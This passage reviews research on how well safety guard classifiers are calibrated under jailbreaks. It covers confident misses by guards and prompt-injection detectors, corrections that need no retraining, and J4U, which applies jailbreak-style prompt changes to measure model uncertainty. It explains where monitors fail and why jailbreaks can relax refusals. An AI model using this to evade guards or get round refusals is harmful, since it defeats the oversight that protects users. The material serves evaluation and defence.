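Most guards had an ECE of zero on answers from GPT-4 and Claude 2, where the attacks mostly failed and the guards only had to recognise clear refusals. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well the guards handle stronger models. On GPT-3.5's answers, the ECE was as high as 0.391.

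Guards can also base their verdict on the prompt when they should be judging the answer. Liu and colleagues replaced the answer with a blank space, which is harmless whatever the prompt. The three Llama Guard models gave "safe" an average probability of about 0.62 after safe prompts but only 0.16 to 0.29 after unsafe ones.

Some newer guards have the same weakness. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, paired the same 250 safe answers with safe prompts and then with unsafe ones. The unsafe prompts raised the share of answers labelled unsafe by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 for WildGuard, but by less than one point for two guards that use separate templates for prompts and answers. These errors are false alarms, but a jailbreak that disguises a harmful request as harmless might push the verdict on the answer towards "safe" in the same way.

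### Three ways to correct the confidence

Liu and colleagues tested three corrections that don't require retraining the guard. All three need the probabilities or scores of the verdict tokens, so they don't work on a hosted guard that doesn't return them.

**Temperature scaling** fits the softmax temperature, T, to a set of labelled examples:

p̂(y) = exp(z(y)/T) / Σ exp(z(y′)/T), over both verdicts y′

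A T above 1 lowers the guard's confidence without changing its verdict. In the example above, a T of 2 lowers 0.98 to 0.875. The system would then send all 980 "safe" verdicts to human reviewers, including the 27 confident misses and 950 verdicts on harmless prompts.

**Contextual calibration** measures the guard's bias by giving it a blank input, then divides by the result:

p̂(y) ∝ p(y | text) / p(y | blank)

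Llama Guard 3 gives a blank prompt a 0.905 probability of being safe. Correcting for this baseline would lower a real prompt's "safe" probability from 0.90 to 0.49 and change the verdict to "unsafe". The correction needs no labelled examples.

**Batch calibration** estimates the bias from a batch of real, unlabelled texts:

log p̂(y) = log p(y | text) − log b(y), where b(y) is the average probability of verdict y over the batch, and the results are rescaled to add up to one

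The table averages the paper's ECE figures over the six guards that judge prompts and the nine that judge answers.

| | No correction | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, ordinary benchmarks | 0.211 | 0.205 | 0.215 | 0.257 |
| Prompts, jailbreaks | 0.508 | 0.491 | 0.439 | 0.542 |
| Answers, ordinary benchmarks | 0.213 | 0.198 | 0.264 | 0.214 |
| Answers, jailbreaks | 0.203 | 0.181 | 0.246 | 0.179 |

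Temperature scaling helped a little in every row. The researchers fitted T on XSTest and applied it to every test set, so it would probably do better with more suitable examples. On one test set, fitting T on XSTest lowered Llama Guard's ECE from 0.286 to 0.260, while fitting it on 100 examples from the same source as the test set lowered it to 0.199. A developer can't easily collect such examples for an attack that nobody has seen yet.

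Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration works best for prompts. It lowered the ECE of five of the six guards on ordinary prompts, but raised WildGuard's from 0.144 to 0.241. The gain on jailbreaks may be partly an artefact of the test, because HarmBench's plain prompts are all harmful and the jailbreak prompts presumably are too. A guard that labelled every prompt in such a set "unsafe" with complete certainty would have an ECE of zero.

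The results fit this explanation. Four guards gave a blank prompt a "safe" probability of at least 0.75, so the correction moved their predictions towards "unsafe", and their ECE on jailbreaks fell by 0.09 to 0.25. Aegis Defensive gave the blank prompt a "safe" probability of only 0.29, so the correction moved its predictions towards "safe", and its ECE rose from 0.404 to 0.545. WildGuard's ECE fell from 0.063 to 0.001 on plain HarmBench prompts, but rose from 0.338 to 0.587 on a dataset in which most prompts are safe.

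Batch calibration, by contrast, can make a guard's probability of "unsafe" too low. If every text in the batch is harmful, the average probability of "unsafe" is high, and dividing by that average lowers the probability for each text. With batch calibration, WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) on plain HarmBench prompts rose to 0.306. A burst of attacks on a live system could have the same effect if the developer estimated the bias from recent traffic.

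### Calibration and human review

Recalibration can work much better than this when the labelled examples resemble the test. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined seven safety benchmarks into one test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, and tested six general-purpose language models and four guards on it. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Fitting one temperature per model on half of the items cut the ECE on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

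Even so, temperature scaling can't change which items have the lowest confidence scores, so reviewers who have time for only the lowest 10% see the same items before and after the correction. Review helps more when the errors are concentrated among the low-confidence items. When Hu sent half of the items to reviewers, the error rate on the rest was 8.4% for Gemma 2 9B, down from 17.3% with no review. For OLMo 2 7B it was still 24.7%, although OLMo had the lowest ECE of the five models the study ranked.

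The dedicated guards were better calibrated than the general-purpose models, with an average ECE of 0.13 compared with 0.205, and they raised fewer false alarms. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. One of the seven benchmarks includes jailbreak-style prompts, but these averages combine them with the other prompts.

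### Whether newer guards are better

Lek and colleagues compared guards from several years on seven ordinary benchmarks. Two guards from 2025, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard 8B, had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.127 and 0.138, higher than the 0.095 and 0.109 of two guards from 2024, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. The average surprisal of the correct label, which rises steeply when a guard assigns high confidence to the wrong label, was 1.69 for Llama Guard 4 and 0.47 for Llama Guard 3.

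Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest ECE, at 0.088. Instead of predicting a verdict token, it measures how probable the text itself is under each label:

s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

Every token in the text contributes to s, so a single alarming phrase should have less influence on the verdict. The researchers didn't report calibration on jailbreaks alone, so it is unclear whether the advantage would hold under attack.

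*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) reports cases where classifiers missed attacks with high confidence. This single-author preprint tested three classifiers that detect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an application passes to a model. Two of them were versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each classifier's threshold to flag about 1% of ordinary prompts, then kept it fixed for other kinds of attack, including a set of 396 jailbreak and role-play prompts. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. Wherever there were enough misses to measure, the classifiers gave the missed attacks an average probability of at least 0.99 of being harmless.

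An ordinary calibration check can fail to reveal this overconfidence. On one set of harmful instructions hidden in documents, a Prompt Guard 2 model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.062 overall but 0.907 on the attacks alone. Biswas proves that m confident misses among N texts can add at most m/N to the overall ECE. With 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, that limit is 0.072 even if the detector misses every attack. These detectors are small classifiers that don't generate text, so the result may not carry over exactly to guards built on larger language models.

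Larger models used as judges can also be confidently wrong. *ObjexMT* (2025) asked several of them to identify the aim of multi-turn jailbreaks and state their confidence. When the stated confidence was at least 0.90, Claude Sonnet 4 was wrong 14.9% of the time and Qwen3-235B was wrong 47.7% of the time.

Other researchers are trying to improve the guard's training. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that teaching a guard to give the same verdict on paraphrases also improves its calibration. *ProbGuard* (2026) trains a guard to estimate risk from the first few tokens of an answer. The researchers sample 16 continuations of each partial answer to compute the risk figure the guard should predict, and they test the method on six jailbreak attacks. This addresses the problem more directly than recalibrating on ordinary prompts, because the test compares the guard's estimates with risk figures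 from jailbroken models.

Until guards are more reliable, developers can have people check some of the confident verdicts too. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) found a weak correlation, 0.31, between a jailbreak classifier's average confidence and its agreement with human checks. The correlation covers just 12 models and isn't statistically significant, so the true relationship could be stronger. The paper recommends that people check at least 10% of replies in safety tests of small models, sampled across models and levels of confidence. In the earlier example, a random 10% of the 927 confident "safe" verdicts would include about three of the 27 missed jailbreaks. Finding them wouldn't stop the attack, but it could alert the developer that the guard was missing jailbreaks with high confidence.

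## Jailbreak-style prompts used to recover hidden uncertainty

Prompt changes borrowed from jailbreaks can also make a model's confidence estimates more accurate. *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) applies such changes to harmless questions and uses the disagreement among the answers to measure uncertainty. The method, called J4U ("Jailbreak for Uncertainty"), needs only the text of the answers, so it works on hosted models that don't return token probabilities.

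The idea is that reinforcement learning, which developers use for both safety and reasoning, makes a model's answers too uniform. Jailbreaks counteract the effects of that training, so a similar prompt might restore some of the lost variety.

### How reinforcement learning concentrates answers

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to write the kinds of answer that earn high rewards. Too much of this can ruin a model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists repeated text and sudden switches of language among the symptoms. Developers therefore usually penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, which is the model as it was before this stage of training. The training tries to maximise:

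Average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref)

Here p is the model's distribution over answers to a question, p_ref is the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving away from the reference. The distribution that maximises this quantity has a simple form:

p_β(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

R(y) is the reward for answer y, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal result of training is therefore the reference model with each answer reweighted according to its reward. For any two answers:

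p_β(y₁) / p_β(y₂) = [p_ref(y₁) / p_ref(y₂)] × exp([R(y₁) − R(y₂)] / β)

Because β divides the difference in reward, a small β greatly magnifies it. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give the example of two answers to which the reference model assigns equal probability. With β at 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

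The next table shows a milder, invented case with three possible answers, whose rewards are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| β = 1 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.01 | Below 0.001 |

Suppose A is the right answer to half of all questions like this one. The reference model's confidence of 0.50 then matches its accuracy. The model with β at 0.05 has the same top answer, so it is also right half the time, but its confidence is 0.99.

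Real models show a similar pattern. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on competition mathematics from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its calibration error from 0.312 to 0.362. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each question, they measured confidence as the share of 50 sampled answers that had the most common meaning. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly every test, while models with further training were often overconfident.

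Nakkiran and colleagues also explain why a base model might be calibrated. Its training penalises it for assigning low probability to real text. If it were 70% confident on questions it answered correctly 60% of the time, it could reduce the penalty by lowering its confidence, so training should remove the error if the correction is easy to learn. Reinforcement learning trains the model to get high rewards, which does not push it to correct this kind of error.

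### Why a larger β should reduce overconfidence

Developers choose β during training, and a user can't change it afterwards. Biéchy and colleagues define a "relaxation operator" as a change to the question that makes the trained model answer as if its developers had used a larger β. They prove that such a change reduces the expected calibration error (ECE) under certain conditions. The proof follows the probability of the model's top answer as β increases:

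dp_β(y)/dβ = [p_β(y)/β²] × (average reward − average reward when the answer is y)

If the reasoning that leads to the top answer earns more than the average reward, the right-hand side is negative, and the model's confidence falls as β rises. For a model that is overconfident at every level of confidence, the ECE is simply:

ECE = average confidence − accuracy

With unlimited samples, accuracy stays the same as long as the top answer to each question doesn't change. Any drop in confidence then reduces the ECE by the same amount. In the example above, raising β from 0.05 to 0.2 cuts the gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.49 to 0.28.

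With K samples per question, the theorem allows an error on the order of √(log(number of options)/K). For ten samples and ten options, this is 0.48, ignoring a constant factor, while the average improvement in the experiments was about 0.07. The theorem therefore guarantees little at the sample size the researchers used, and the evidence for J4U comes from its measured results.

### Where the assumptions may fail

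The proof assumes that training reached the ideal solution. Biéchy and colleagues apply the same formula to several training algorithms, including GRPO, which is common for reasoning models. But GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may in practice use a different version of the penalty, whose ideal solution has another form. GRPO can also cause overconfidence by itself. In a synthetic test in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), standard GRPO led to an ECE of 0.239, and removing one of its scaling steps reduced the ECE to at most 0.005 with equal accuracy. A prompt that imitated a larger β wouldn't necessarily correct this overconfidence.

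The formula is also hard to reconcile with overconfidence when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a reference model gives the right answer a probability of only 0.10, training with β at 0.1 should raise it to 0.9996, making the model almost certain of the right answer. The theory can explain confident mistakes only if the reward sometimes favours wrong answers or the model hasn't learned to apply the reward to new questions. In the second case, the formula doesn't describe the model on those questions.

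The change must also be small enough to keep the same top answer. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which one answer has a reward of 1.0 and another has a reward of 0.75 but is more likely under the reference model. The top answer switches from the first to the second when β rises above about 0.132. Crossing such a point can change accuracy as well as confidence.

Moving too far could also make a model underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned step by step, because the most common answer was nearly always right but only a modest share of the samples agreed on it. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the reference model has usually already had supervised fine-tuning, so it often isn't a base model.

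An actual prompt is most likely to break the assumption that it changes only β. A strange prompt can make the question harder to read, distract the model, or affect some questions more than others. Any of these could make the answers more varied without bringing the model closer to its reference.

### The experiment

Biéchy and colleagues tested three open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B, gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-32B, and one proprietary model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They used up to 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. SuperGPQA covers graduate-level subjects, and Humanity's Last Exam contains very hard expert questions. On SynthPAI, the models had to guess an author's gender from a synthetic Reddit post, and they were right only 56% to 61% of the time.

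The baseline was repeated sampling, which collects ten answers to the same prompt and uses the share of the most common answer as the confidence. J4U works the same way, except that it makes a new random change to the question each time. J4U-Suffix adds meaningless characters, J4U-Art obscures the form of one word, and J4U-Prog restructures the question so that the model has to reconstruct it. The other methods tested were rephrasing, in which the model rewords the question before each answer, and verbalised confidence, in which a separate instance of the model rates each answer.

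Besides ECE, they used two measures that also account for the probabilities of the other options. The negative log-likelihood is the average surprisal of the right answer across questions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each option's probability and its outcome, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better on both measures.

The table shows average changes from repeated sampling across the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy is in percentage points, and the figure for rephrasing comes from the separate results for each model.

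| Method | ECE | Negative log-likelihood | Brier score | Accuracy | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | +8.6% | +5.0% | +3.5% | −0.5 | +135% |
| Rephrasing | −3.1% | −2.0% | +2.0% | −2.5 | +63% |
| J4U-Suffix | −2.9% | −6.4% | −1.7% | −0.1 | 0% |
| J4U-Prog | −15.8% | −14.4% | −4.4% | −1.7 | +11% |
| J4U-Art | −13.8% | −14.5% | −4.8% | −0.8 | +27% |

J4U-Prog and J4U-Art clearly did better than the older methods. Across 36 comparisons (12 combinations, each scored on three measures of calibration), J4U-Art improved the result by a statistically significant amount in 18 and J4U-Prog in 12. Rephrasing improved three and worsened three, and verbalised confidence improved none. J4U also took less time than either older method because it can send all ten prompts at once. Most of the benefit of extra samples came from the first five.

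Verbalised confidence might perform better with a different set-up. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, has the model state its confidence together with its answer and averages that confidence only over the samples that gave the majority answer.

The improvement varied a lot between models. These are averages of the ECE over the three datasets:

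| Model | Repeated sampling | Rephrasing | J4U-Prog | J4U-Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

All four models remained badly calibrated. On Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen3-4B was right 12% of the time with an ECE of 0.73, which implies an average confidence of about 0.85. J4U-Prog lowered its average confidence to about 0.70, with an accuracy of 11%. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the only significant gain from either variant was with J4U-Art on the gender task. Biéchy and colleagues suggest that this model and gpt-oss-20b may be more robust to jailbreak-style changes.

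The 14.5% reduction in negative log-likelihood mostly means that more questions had at least one right answer among their ten samples. If none of the ten samples contains the right answer, its estimated probability is zero and its surprisal is infinite, so Biéchy and colleagues capped the value at 34.5. For a question with two options, changing one of ten wrong samples to the right answer lowers the negative log-likelihood from 34.5 to 2.3, but lowers the Brier score only from 1 to 0.81. The researchers base their conclusions mainly on the other two measures.

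### Recovered uncertainty or added noise

When a model is overconfident, almost anything that makes its answers vary can lower its ECE, including rewording that damages the question. For example, when DeepSeek-R1-32B rephrased the SuperGPQA questions, its accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, yet its ECE improved from 0.33 to 0.28 because its confidence fell even further. The Brier score and negative log-likelihood both got worse.

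To check whether J4U only adds noise, the researchers tested it on GSM8K, where the models were right about 95% of the time and already well calibrated. Replacing 10% of the words with random ones raised the ECE from about 0.04 to between 0.17 and 0.25. With J4U, the ECE never exceeded 0.06, and none of the changes in accuracy or ECE was significant. This is good evidence that the models could still understand the questions. But the researchers tried random words only on these easy questions, where lower confidence was bound to worsen calibration. On the hard datasets, random words might have reduced the ECE as well.

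Accuracy on the harder questions also gives some reason for doubt. No J4U variant reduced it significantly in any single test, but J4U-Prog and J4U-Art both reduced it on SuperGPQA in all four models, by 3 to 7 points. Although the tests aren't independent, because they share questions, the pattern suggests the prompts sometimes change the top answer, which the theorem rules out. The paper's average relative accuracy gain of 7.0% for J4U-Art is misleading because it depends on DeepSeek-R1-32B going from 7% to 14% on Humanity's Last Exam.

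Biéchy and colleagues looked for two other signs of relaxation. The entropy of the sampled answers rose by an average of 64.6% with J4U-Prog and 47.7% with J4U-Art, and the models' written reasoning became more varied. They acknowledge that this is only indirect evidence. Rephrasing also raised entropy significantly in 9 of the 12 combinations, but it did not consistently improve calibration.

The paper doesn't report AUROC either, so it is unclear how much better J4U separates right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score partly reflects this ability, and it improved much less than the ECE.

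Raising the temperature may be a simpler remedy where users control the sampling settings. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the calibration of a model trained with human feedback. Biéchy and colleagues sampled the open-weight models at 0.7, which sharpens the distribution, and didn't compare J4U with a higher temperature. GPT-5.6 Luna doesn't let users set the temperature, so a method like J4U that changes only the prompt is more useful there. However, J4U depends on prompts that providers are trying to make ineffective.

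Developers can also address the problem in training. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards a model's right answers when they agree with its other sampled answers and its wrong ones when they disagree. It is difficult to train for calibration without losing accuracy, which fell under the existing methods that *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* tested.

### What follows for harmful requests

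The experiments used only harmless questions with multiple-choice or exact-match answers, and didn't test whether the same changes would bypass any of the models' refusals. They show that prompts modelled on jailbreaks can spread probability over more answers, but not that successful jailbreaks do so.

The theory can be extended to refusals, although Biéchy and colleagues don't do this. Suppose a reference model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.20, and reinforcement learning raises that to 0.98. Doubling β would lower the refusal probability to 0.78 and raise the entropy of the decision from 0.098 to 0.53. Even an unlimited increase in β would only return the refusal probability to 0.20, with an entropy of 0.50. A jailbreak that worked purely by relaxation would therefore leave the model less certain than before, which fits the detection studies that found higher entropy under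 attack. But some attacks might make the model comply with probability 0.98, well above the reference model's 0.80, which would return the entropy to 0.098. Relaxation can't explain such an attack, so there is no reason under the theory to expect high uncertainty from it.

J4U's results also provide little evidence about token-level uncertainty scores, because each of its ten answers comes from a differently altered prompt. Suppose five of the prompts make a model choose one option with probability 0.99, and the other five make it choose another option with the same probability. The pooled answers split evenly, with an entropy of 0.69, but the entropy for each prompt is only 0.056. Someone who sends only one of these prompts would get an answer that looks almost certain. Repeating one altered prompt ten times would show how much of J4U's added uncertainty comes from the model's distribution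 and how much comes from differences between prompts.
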